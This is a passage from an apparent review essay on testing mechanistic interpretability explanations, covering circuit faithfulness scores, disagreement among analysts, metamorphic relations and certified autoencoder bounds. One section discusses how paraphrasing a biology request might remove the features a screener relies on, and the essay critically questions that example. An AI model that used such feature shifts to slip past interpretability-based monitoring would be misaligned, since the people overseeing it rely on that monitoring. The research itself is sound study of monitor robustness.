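In the first experiment, the team took published circuits for four tasks and replaced some of their parts with parts from outside the circuit. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. For Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation. In those misranked zero-ablation pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's, on average. The team also found misranked pairs in ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose models have known mechanisms.

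The second experiment compared circuits that search methods had actually produced. The team ran four methods 30 times each on every task, and compared only circuits found by the same method. These are the results under resampling for the four tasks with published circuits:

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average difference in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
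| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals to what they call context distortion. Ablation leaves a circuit's parts in place but changes the signals they receive, so the parts may compute something they never would in the intact model. A circuit could then score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the second experiment that differed in Q by at least half a point and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the other replacements as they were. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a restoration that made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

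### Other reasons for a reversal

Q is another circuit score, taken under resampling, and not a direct view of how a circuit works inside the intact model. If F under zero ablation disagrees with Q under resampling, we learn that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. The 53.4% for Greater-Than could therefore be a more extreme case of what Miller and colleagues had already found.

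F and Q also measure different things, since F compares distributions and Q counts answers. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.99 on one prompt and 0.51 on another. One circuit gives 0.80 and 0.51, and a second gives 0.99 and 0.49. The first circuit matches both of the model's answers and the second matches only one, but the second has a lower average KL divergence (0.0004, compared with 0.09). The pair therefore counts as misranked, even though both numbers are accurate and the context hasn't distorted anything.

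Many of the reversals are also small. Among the misranked pairs that search methods produced for the four published tasks, the median difference in Q under resampling was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by 5 points or more. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations for each, a difference of 0.67 points is typically two answers out of 300. F and Q came from different prompts, so chance alone could reverse pairs this close.

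Geng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing distributions and counting answers can rank circuits differently. They argue that the difference matters if it leads researchers to choose substantially worse circuits in practice. In the experiment with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resampling for the published tasks led to a loss of at least 5 points, with the same kind of ablation used for F and Q. The problem isn't specific to KL divergence, which misranked 18.0% of the pairs from search methods. Scores based on logit differences and on probability differences misranked 16.4% and 17.6%. Geng and colleagues also accept that matching the model's answers doesn't show that a circuit has recovered the mechanism.

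The restoration experiment is harder to interpret. For each pair, the team tried up to 50 randomly chosen restorations and counted a success if any of them worked. If an arbitrary disturbance had a 6% chance of reversing a close ranking, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and a success had to hold on both sets of prompts, so chance probably doesn't explain all the successes. But 92 of the cases succeeded at the broadest level, where the team restored 80% of the groups and so removed most of the original intervention. As the team points out, restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed. The team ran no matched controls, such as applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs and counting how many become misranked.

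The study therefore gives good evidence that faithfulness scores aren't a reliable way to choose between circuits of similar quality, but weaker evidence that context distortion is the main reason.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Researchers usually report the circuit from one set of choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined what would happen if a second competent analyst studied the same model with the same tool but different settings. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". Mahale argues that a circuit-level account is worth filing only if another analyst would file something compatible.

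The study covers GPT-2 small on IOI and varies seven choices:

- the quantity that the search optimises
- the type of ablation
- the source of the altered prompts
- the metric used to evaluate circuits
- the threshold for accepting a circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement describes the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

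If n statements out of N are of a given type, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements is

1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

summed over the types. The result was 73.2%. Early layers accounted for 47.9% of the statements and late layers for 43.6%, so the analyses were almost evenly split on where in the network the behaviour arises. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common.

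| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any other single choice. Fixing any one of the other choices lowered the rate by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

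Mahale proposes a criterion for filing that is not part of the Act. A statement is fit to file at tolerance α if the most common statement makes up at least 1 − α of the total. The loosest tolerance in the study was 20%, which requires a share of at least 80%. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers, made up 41.1%, so it failed at every tolerance in the study.

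When circuits of the same size were compared, discovered circuits produced different statements in 27.5% of pairs and random circuits in 42.3%. The search methods do find something, but their results still vary a great deal. Without matching for size, random circuits differed less often than discovered ones, in 67.7% of pairs. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and always produces the same statement.

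The acceptance rule affects these figures. It rejected 52.3% of the combinations overall. It rejected only 0.3% of those using comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance falls without the circuit, but 77.9% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the statements, although it made up a quarter of the planned combinations.

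About a third of the accepted circuits contained only ten connections. Circuits this small gave the right answer about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing between two names. Few analysts would offer one as a full account of how the model does the task, so the 73.2% partly reflects a lenient rule. But larger circuits also produced different statements, in 34% to 58% of pairs at every size from 20 to 2,000 connections. No pairs differed at 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which helps bring the average down to 27.1%.

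The calculation behind the 73.2% gives every combination of settings equal weight, but analysts don't choose settings at random, so the figure is also not the probability that two real analysts would disagree. Mahale studied one model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on another model, Pythia-160m.

### A second analyst as a pseudo-oracle

In software testing terms, Mahale's second analyst is a pseudo-oracle. If one analyst places a mechanism mainly in the early layers and another places the same mechanism mainly in the late layers, they can't both be right. The disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, or whether several incompatible circuits satisfy the tests equally well.

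The analysts' circuits seem to differ in what they compute as well as in their connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, but if Mahale's circuits did, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Any two of them agreed on whether a prompt's answer came out right or wrong 60.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the raw agreement reached 92%.

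This is evidence against the objection but doesn't settle it, because ablation can itself cause errors. Two circuits that are part of the same mechanism might fail on different prompts because each receives different replacement signals.

Agreement between analysts would be weaker evidence than disagreement, as it is for programs. All of Mahale's analyses used the same software library. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the library's own standard task, which was easy to notice. A fault that silently pushed every circuit towards the early layers would have looked like agreement between analysts.

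The filing criterion has the same weakness, because it measures whether analyses agree, not whether their statement is true. Among circuits with 5,000 or more connections, every analysis gave the same statement, so the criterion would pass that statement with a share of 100%. Random circuits of that size also all give a single statement, so agreement at this size is no evidence that the search has found the mechanism.

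### Choosing settings until an explanation passes

An analyst who can choose the settings after seeing the results has many ways to reach a pass. For example, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the normalised logit difference of Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit was 96% under mean ablation and 64% under resampling. It was 91% under optimal ablation, a method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that replaces each signal with a constant chosen to disturb the model's output as little as possible. If a pass requires 85%, the circuit passes two of the three tests, and the analyst could report only those two.

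The analyst also chooses the altered prompts, which can move the score's zero point. Suppose the altered prompts reverse the right answer, so that the average logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompts and −3.5 with everything resampled. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 doesn't favour either name, but it scores (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5), or 50%. If the altered prompts instead used unrelated names and gave a logit difference of 0 with everything resampled, the same circuit would score 0%.

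The analyst can also keep adding connections until the circuit passes. For each of two search methods, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports the smallest circuit that reached 85% on a separate set of prompts. EAP-IG needed 6,498 connections, about a fifth of the network, and Edge Pruning needed about 260. Both circuits were selected for reaching the threshold, so knowing that they passed is of little use without knowing their size.

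Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a pass, even if the analyst acts in good faith. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a false explanation had a 5% chance of passing, and a pass raised the probability that an explanation was true from 50% to 95%. If the analyst tries ten settings and reports any pass, a false explanation has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the attempts are independent. A true one is almost certain to pass at least once, so a reported pass raises the probability to only 71%. In practice, results from different settings are correlated, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a reader can't correct for it without knowing how many settings the analyst tried.

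### Limiting the analyst's freedom

The simplest remedy is to fix the choices in advance. An analyst can publish the metric, ablation, prompts and threshold before running the test, as Mahale did for the multiverse of analyses. A benchmark can also impose the same choices on everyone. For example, Mueller and colleagues fix the altered prompt for each example and keep one set of test prompts private. Fixing the choices prevents selective reporting and makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the choices right. If every analyst had to use identical settings and prompts, disagreement would fall to zero whether or not the resulting circuit was correct. In Mahale's study, analysts still disagreed 59.4% of the time when only the metric, the most influential choice, was fixed. Analysts can at least follow Miller and colleagues' advice and justify each setting by the claim under test.

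If the IOI circuit scores between 64% and 96% depending on the ablation, reporting that range is more useful than reporting either figure alone. Mahale's protocol requires the analyst to list the defensible options with a citation for each, and to report how many combinations failed to produce a circuit. Someone must still decide which options are defensible. An analyst could add several similar settings that favour one statement and so raise the share of analyses that support it. Including poor analyses, such as those that accept circuits of ten connections, can also make a sound explanation look less stable than it is.

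A further remedy is to use several scores at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library called CircuitKIT that runs six checks on a circuit:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Normalised score when signals outside the circuit come from an altered prompt |
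| Ablation | Normalised score when zeros or means replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits found from different samples of the data |
| Robustness | Change in the patching score when the prompts are paraphrased or otherwise altered |
| Baselines | Advantage over random circuits and circuits chosen by size of weights |
| Generalisation | Score on a related task divided by score on the original task |

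The library reports results for several types of ablation. By default it also leaves negative scores and scores above 100% unchanged, and it marks a score as invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. These are improvements. For example, limiting scores to between 0% and 100% would make the IOI circuits that scored 117% and 149% look perfect.

Some of the checks are easy to pass, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits outperformed every one of the 100 equal-sized random circuits used for comparison, so that test can't help to choose between them. The generalisation score is a ratio, so a circuit that recovers 20% on both tasks gets a perfect 1. The stability check can't detect an error that the search method makes on every sample.

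Several scores can also be wrong together. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between pairs of circuits from search methods, using the four published tasks and three types of ablation. In 1,354 of them, the scores based on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference were all better for the circuit with the lower Q. Two of CircuitKIT's checks use the same normalised formula, with logit difference as the default metric, so a circuit that omits the cause of the model's errors could score well on both.

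Seth and colleagues' six checks don't include a circuit's agreement with the model on the model's errors, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends reporting separately from agreement on its right answers. Both figures are necessary because, with only two candidate names, a circuit that always chose the wrong one would match all of the model's errors and none of its right answers.

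## Metamorphic relations as tests of an explanation

Faithfulness scores compare a circuit with the model on a fixed set of prompts. Researchers can also change the prompts or the network in a known way and check whether the explanation changes as it should. This method, called metamorphic testing, is useful because it doesn't require a correct explanation for comparison.

### Testing a program without knowing the answers

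Testers usually move on once a program has passed a test. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed using passed tests to build new ones. The tester assumes that the program still contains a mistake, thinks about which mistakes are common in programs of that kind, and chooses further inputs that would expose them.

One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of what remains. Because of a small bug, the program also skips the next entry whenever it discards the lower half. When asked to find 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither is in the list.

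*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration, a program that computes sines. Most people don't know the sine of 12 radians, so they can't tell whether an output of −0.5365 is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should give the same output for 12 and for π − 12. If the outputs differ, the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the correct value.

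A program that returns 0 for every input also passes this test, because 0 = 0. So does one that computes x(π − x), and trying a million random values of x wouldn't expose either. Relations that aren't equalities can have the same weakness. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should never report more results after the user adds a keyword. An engine that reported the same number of results for every query would pass.

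The survey calls a relation tight if random outputs are unlikely to satisfy it. By this standard, sin(x) = sin(π − x) is tighter than sin(x) ≠ sin(π − x/2), since two random numbers nearly always differ. Yet a program that always returns 0 satisfies the tight relation and fails the loose one, which the true sine function satisfies for almost every x. A relation that catches random outputs well may therefore be useless for catching constant ones.

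Metamorphic testing is well established. Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on it published from 1998 to 2015. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method has found real bugs in compilers, search engines and autonomous-driving software, and that it is the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades.

### Relations on the model, the explanation, or both

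When testers apply the method to language models, they usually test the model's answers. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes typical relations, such as that a paraphrase or a synonym shouldn't change the label a model gives to a text. An explanation adds something else to compare, so there are three kinds of relation:

- A behaviour relation compares the model's outputs. If we exchange "Mary" and "John" throughout an IOI prompt, the model's preferred name should change from "Mary" to "John".
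- An explanation relation compares explanations. If we reword the prompt without changing its meaning, a circuit search should find the same heads.
- A joint relation compares the explanation's predictions with the model. If the explanation implies that some change to the prompt will reverse a particular signal, that signal should reverse inside the network.

Only joint relations test whether the explanation is true of the model, because a model could satisfy every behaviour relation through a mechanism nobody has thought of, and an explanation could satisfy every explanation relation without describing the model at all.

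### Changing the order of the names

The three relations that follow for the IOI circuit are illustrations rather than published tests, though published results bear on each.

The first is to swap the two names at the start of the prompt, so that it reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should still be "Mary", but a signal inside the network should reverse. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the main signal from the S-inhibition heads is about position, and steers later heads away from either the first or the second name in the opening clause. John was second and is now first, so the signal should now steer them away from the first name.

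If the answer changed, the model would have violated a behaviour relation. If the answer stayed the same but the position signal didn't reverse, the claim about the S-inhibition heads would be wrong. Wang and colleagues in effect ran this test by patching in a reversed position signal. The model then favoured "John", so the explanation passes.

If the search found different heads for the two orders, the claim about location would be incomplete. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared one prompt of each order using sparse autoencoder features. The results largely agreed with the published circuit but showed subtle differences between the two orders, which earlier work had not distinguished.

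We could also exchange the names everywhere, which should reverse the answer. Let d be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A strict relation would require d to change sign but keep its size. Suppose d goes from 4.1 to −2.9. These values are 0.6 + 3.5 and 0.6 − 3.5, where 3.5 is the part that depends on who is the indirect object and 0.6 is a constant offset in favor of "Mary". The strict relation fails, but perhaps only because the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" regardless of the sentence, which the three-step algorithm was never meant to explain.

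### Rewording the template

The second relation covers paraphrases of the prompt, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The answer, the heads and their roles should all stay the same.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much circuits overlap when the prompts are paraphrased. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average across models and tasks was 0.80. Two circuits of 100 connections each would need to share about 89 to reach this figure.

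Whether an overlap of 0.80 is a pass depends on what it is compared with. The overlap was lower when the researchers kept the wording and drew a new random sample from the same prompts, so a relation that required identical circuits would fail even without rewording. It makes more sense to ask whether rewording changes the circuit more than resampling does, and on these averages it doesn't. *Certified Circuits* (2026), however, cites this line of research as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits markedly.

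Other evidence suggests that some templates do use different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits and recommends a separate search for each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also discusses a study in which the circuits for IOI templates fell into families. If so, a violation shows that the explanation covers fewer prompts than its author thought, but not that it gives the heads the wrong roles.

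*Certified Circuits* guarantees that a circuit's structure will stay the same if the set of examples changes by no more than a stated amount. This would rule out an unstable search as the cause of a violation. But a stable circuit can still be the wrong one, and the paper distinguishes its guarantee from one about the faithfulness of a fixed circuit.

### Rewriting the network

The third relation changes the network instead of the prompt. The simplest change is to renumber the heads in a layer, so that head 9.6 becomes 9.9 and vice versa. This doesn't change the computation, so the explanation should be the same except for the labels. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that ACDC's output depends on the order in which it goes through the connections. If renumbering changes that order, ACDC could return a different circuit for the same computation.

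A less obvious rewrite changes the numbers inside a head. A head produces its output by multiplying its input by a matrix V and then by a matrix O. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace V with AV and O with OA⁻¹ (and adjust the bias to match). The head's output stays exactly the same because OA⁻¹AV = OV. The claim that head 9.9 copies names should still hold after this rewrite, but a claim about what the twelfth number inside the head represents generally won't, which shows that it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

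We could also split a head into two copies that each write half of the original output. Suppose ablating the original head lowers the logit difference by 1, and a search keeps any head whose ablation lowers it by at least 0.6. After the split, ablating either copy lowers the logit difference by only about 0.5, so the search drops both. This violation reveals a fault in the search method, because the two copies together still do what the original head did.

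A rewrite leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a violation can't be due to a change in its behaviour, which is an advantage over changing the prompt. The difficulty is deciding which rewrites to allow. As with the rewrites in causal scrubbing, allowing a giant table of inputs and outputs would be too permissive, because a correct explanation of the original mechanism should not hold for the table. The relation should therefore allow only rewrites that preserve the intermediate results the explanation refers to.

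### Five relations for feature attributions

Spieker and colleagues ran their metamorphic tests on feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input mattered. They used a dataset of Californian house prices with eight input features and a dataset of wine quality with 11. They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine.

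They tested two attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions near one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. The team shifted features by a fixed amount and checked five relations:

- Ranking: shifting the feature with the highest score should move the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest.
- Agreement: if two models have the same top feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction.
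- Divergence: if two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.
- Irrelevance: shifting a feature with a score near zero should barely affect the prediction or the explanation.
- Proportionality: if the top two features score 0.8 and 0.4, shifting the first should move the prediction about twice as much.

| Violation rate | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
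|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Agreement | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Divergence | 76% | 72% | 66% | Not applicable |
| Irrelevance | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportionality | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores are much better at ordering the features than at measuring their effects. Even so, the ranking result overstates how well they order the features, because it compares only the top feature with the bottom one. Across all the features, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only about 0.3 for both on wine. Random scores would give a correlation of about zero.

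The table has no figure for LIME on the wine data because LIME gave practically every model the same top feature on every input. The divergence relation applies only when two models have different top features, so there was almost nothing to test. Counting pairs to which the relation doesn't apply as passes would give LIME a perfect score. Spieker and colleagues point out that this score would reflect an absence of divergence, and they can't yet tell whether one feature really dominates in all 27 models or LIME fails to detect differences between them. They avoid the misleading score by reporting how often each relation applied.

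The results concern attributions, not mechanisms. The team also tested only standard models for tables of data and left language models to future work.

Someone could write similar relations for circuits. For example, ablating heads that are essential according to an explanation should lower the logit difference more than ablating minor ones. But GPT-2 small might violate this relation even if the explanation were right, because backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated.

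### Features that change when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff tested the relation that the most active features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders should stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They used models from five families and three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the word under study, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

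The table gives the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the change, as a Jaccard index averaged over layers.

| Model and replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
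| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means that about five do.

These overlaps come from a search for the worst case, however, not from typical paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases of each sentence through the model and recorded the activations at one word, chosen for its many meanings. They then took the smallest box containing those activations, in which each coordinate can vary independently between its lowest and highest recorded values, and searched it for the point where the top features differed most from the original ones.

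Most points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence. If two activations differ in all 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream, they are opposite corners of a box with 2^768 corners. The figures in the table therefore show how badly the features can behave near real activations, but they don't measure how often a synonym changes the features.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking example, a request that begins "Describe how someone could culture a sample". For this request, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concern biology, and a person screening requests might notice them and refuse. The allowed changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody", and the search found a point in the resulting box where none of the four biology features was in the top eight. That point is not the activation for the sentence with "somebody", so the example doesn't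 show that this synonym would mislead the person screening.

Even when the features change, the explanation may still be accurate. The underlying model's most likely next token changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model processes two sentences differently, an accurate description of its activations should differ too. Ladner and Althoff accept this, and expect stable features only from a robust model.

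They also point out that perfect stability can be worthless. Like the sine program that always returns 0, an autoencoder can pass the test trivially. If its biases are so large that the same harmless features are always the most active, the overlap is 1 for every paraphrase, whatever the model is doing.

### Certifying the gap between a model and its replacement

Ladner and Althoff's answer is to check that the replacement stays close to the model throughout the box. For an autoencoder, they look for a number δ such that

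‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every activation h in the box

where SAE(h) is the reconstruction and ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the output of the MLP layer.

Testing sample points can't establish this, because it might miss the worst point. The researchers therefore use a verifier, a program that calculates with the whole box at once. At each step, the verifier encloses all the possible results in a simple shape that may be somewhat too large, so the final δ may be larger than the true worst error but can't be smaller. A search for bad points gives a lower limit on that error, so the true value lies between the two.

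A small enough δ rules out the constant autoencoder. Suppose the autoencoder always gives the same reconstruction, and two activations differ by d in some coordinate. The reconstruction can't be closer than d/2 to both of them in that coordinate, so δ must be at least d/2. The certificate therefore rules out constant features only if δ is less than half the range of the activations it covers.

The published bounds are often too large for that. In the first layer of GPT-2, the certified error of the autoencoder was below 1, which Ladner and Althoff say is comparable to the changes they saw in the model's own activations. The errors grew in later layers. At layer 6, they retrained the autoencoder to make it easier to certify, which reduced the median bound by about 90%, to roughly 50. The median half-width of the boxes at this layer was 0.69. For a typical sentence, a replacement that returned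 the centre of the box for every paraphrase would be off by at most 0.69 in any coordinate. The centre would differ between sentences, but the replacement would miss every difference between paraphrases of the same sentence.

Retraining also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made ordinary reconstruction somewhat worse. It did not make the features much more stable. The verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 would remain throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of the model itself.

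Even a better bound wouldn't show that people had labelled the features correctly, or that the autoencoder had a feature for everything that matters. The current certificates also cover only one layer at a time. At layer 6, the boxes were about five times too small to join the layers into a guarantee for the whole model.

### Requiring the explanation to change

Circuits have their own version of the constant explanation. A "circuit" that contains the whole network is perfectly stable under every rewording, and large circuits are fairly stable for the same reason. If two random circuits each contain a share q of the connections, the expected overlap is about

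q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

which is 5% when q is 0.1 and 82% when q is 0.9. A stability figure therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the size of the circuits.

Vague explanations also pass metamorphic tests. For example, "The attention heads work out which name to give" remains true however we reword an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, because it makes no claim that a rewording could contradict.

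The remedy is to pair each relation that requires something to stay the same with one that requires something to change. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* provides a good test of this idea, although it concerns language models' written explanations of how to fix a bug, not mechanistic explanations. Its method, MetaReJ, makes five versions of the faulty program that contain the same bug and five that contain a different one. The model explains how to fix each version, then judges whether each explanation also applies to the original program. The correct answer is yes for versions with the same bug and no for the others. If the model answers incorrectly more than half the time, MetaReJ rejects the original explanation.

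People had judged 1,756 explanations from three repair systems and found 1,217 incorrect. The researchers tried MetaReJ with both relations and with each alone. The ranges cover the three systems.

| Relations used | Incorrect explanations rejected | Correct explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50–72% | 72–91% |
| Same bug only | 11–31% | 80–93% |
| Different bug only | 77–92% | 9–45% |

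Most of the incorrect explanations passed when the test used only the relation that requires sameness, and most of the correct ones failed when it used only the relation that requires change. Combining the two still leaves many errors, and false passes occurred most often because the model repeated its mistaken reasoning consistently. The method can check only consistency, because the same model writes the explanations and judges them.

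For the IOI circuit, we could pair rewording the prompt with changing the second "John" to "Mary". The rewording should preserve the answer and the position signal, and the name change should reverse both. The vague explanation makes no prediction about the position signal, so it can't pass this pair of tests.

It also helps to check how activity inside the network changes, because a circuit can give the same answer as the full model while working differently. When Nainani and colleagues added a second "Mary" to the prompt, the full model and the isolated circuit both usually preferred the right name. But in the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attended mainly to "John", because ablation had cut the head off from the other words. The original prompts couldn't have revealed this difference, since only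 one name occurs twice in them.

A metamorphic relation that requires the output to change should also specify by how much. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to design prompts that would confuse GPT-2 small by repeating the indirect object's name. On similar prompts from Nainani and colleagues, the model's accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points. The explanation passes if the relation requires only a decline in accuracy. But the three-step algorithm implies that the model can no longer do the task on these prompts, and the explanation fails if the relation requires that. Wang and colleagues also concede that people could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, so finding them is limited evidence for the circuit.

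### When the model violates the relation

A violation may result from a model error. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small gave the right name on 79.7% of IOI prompts. If its errors on a prompt and on a paraphrase were independent, it would get exactly one of the two right in 2 × 0.797 × 0.203, or about 32%, of pairs. By the easier standard of preferring the right name to the wrong one, its accuracy is 99.3%, and the figure would be about 1.4%. Errors on similar prompts are probably correlated, which would lower both figures, but the choice of standard could still determine whether the relation appears to hold.

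A joint relation tests the explanation on pairs where a paraphrase changes the model's answer. The explanation should identify a signal that also changed, and patching that signal back to its original value should restore the answer. An explanation that stays the same on such a pair has missed something, even though it passes the stability test. Researchers could discard these pairs to make the remaining violations easier to interpret, but they would lose the cases in which a good explanation has the most to explain.

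### Who chooses the relations

The person who proposes an explanation usually also chooses the relations. Li and colleagues say that finding relations by hand depends heavily on the tester's knowledge, skill and experience. A language model can suggest some, but the relations ChatGPT suggested for testing an automated parking system varied in quality, and people had to check them.

An analyst who wants the IOI circuit to pass could replace "store" with "shop", "market" and "bakery" and report three successes. These changes hardly affect the mechanism, so a false explanation would probably pass too. Evidence from software testing suggests choosing changes that disturb the computation more. Segura and colleagues describe an experiment with 83 faulty programs in which relations caught more faults when the second run's path through the code differed more from the first's. By analogy, changing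 the order of the names is a better test than replacing "store", because it should reverse a signal the answer depends on.

In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note that most studies use an arbitrary set of relations and never measure how thorough it is. They propose that each input should take part in at least k relations that place different requirements on the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test suites that scored higher on their measure usually found more faults. Under this rule, the three replacements for "store" would count as one relation, because they all require the answer to stay the same. An analyst would have to add others, such as exchanging the names or repeating "Mary". But the analyst could still choose k relations that the explanation is already known to satisfy, so the rule works better if someone who doubts the explanation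 chooses them.

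## Partial oracles and the rival explanations they let through

An explanation can satisfy every metamorphic relation on an analyst's list and still be false, because these relations are partial oracles, which accept some incorrect results along with the correct ones.

Just and Schweiggert (2011), in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, define a partial oracle as one that checks a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. Their example is the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x). A sine program that breaks this rule is faulty, but programs that return x, 2 sin(x) or sin(3x) also obey it. Adding the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x) excludes x but not the other two. Adding one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, excludes those as well.

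Tests of explanations work in the same way. If E is the set of explanations under consideration and T is a set of tests, the survivors are

S(T) = {e in E : e passes every test in T}

A new test can only remove explanations from this set. The true explanation survives if it is in E and every test checks a necessary condition. How much we learn from a pass depends on how many other explanations survive.

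Software testers can estimate this by mutation analysis, in which they insert small faults into a program and count how many of the faulty versions a test detects. Just and Schweiggert did this with part of an encoder for the JPEG 2000 image format. They made 2,183 faulty versions, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and tested them with five metamorphic relations. One relation was that flipping an image along its diagonal should flip the output in the same way. They left out altered versions that behave exactly like the original, since no test could detect those.

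The mutation score is the share of faulty versions detected. In one of their illustrations, a perfect oracle would detect 882 of 900 faulty versions on the chosen inputs, and the partial oracle detects 750, for a score of 83%. Of the 150 that pass, 18 do so because the inputs never expose the fault, and 132 because the oracle is only partial.

Just and Schweiggert also warn that a partial oracle for a whole system can be weaker than one for its parts. If one component is linear but the system isn't, a tester can check linearity only on the component. Similarly, a test of a circuit's final output may accept explanations that a test of individual heads would reject.

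### Three statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. Each test has a null hypothesis, which the researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

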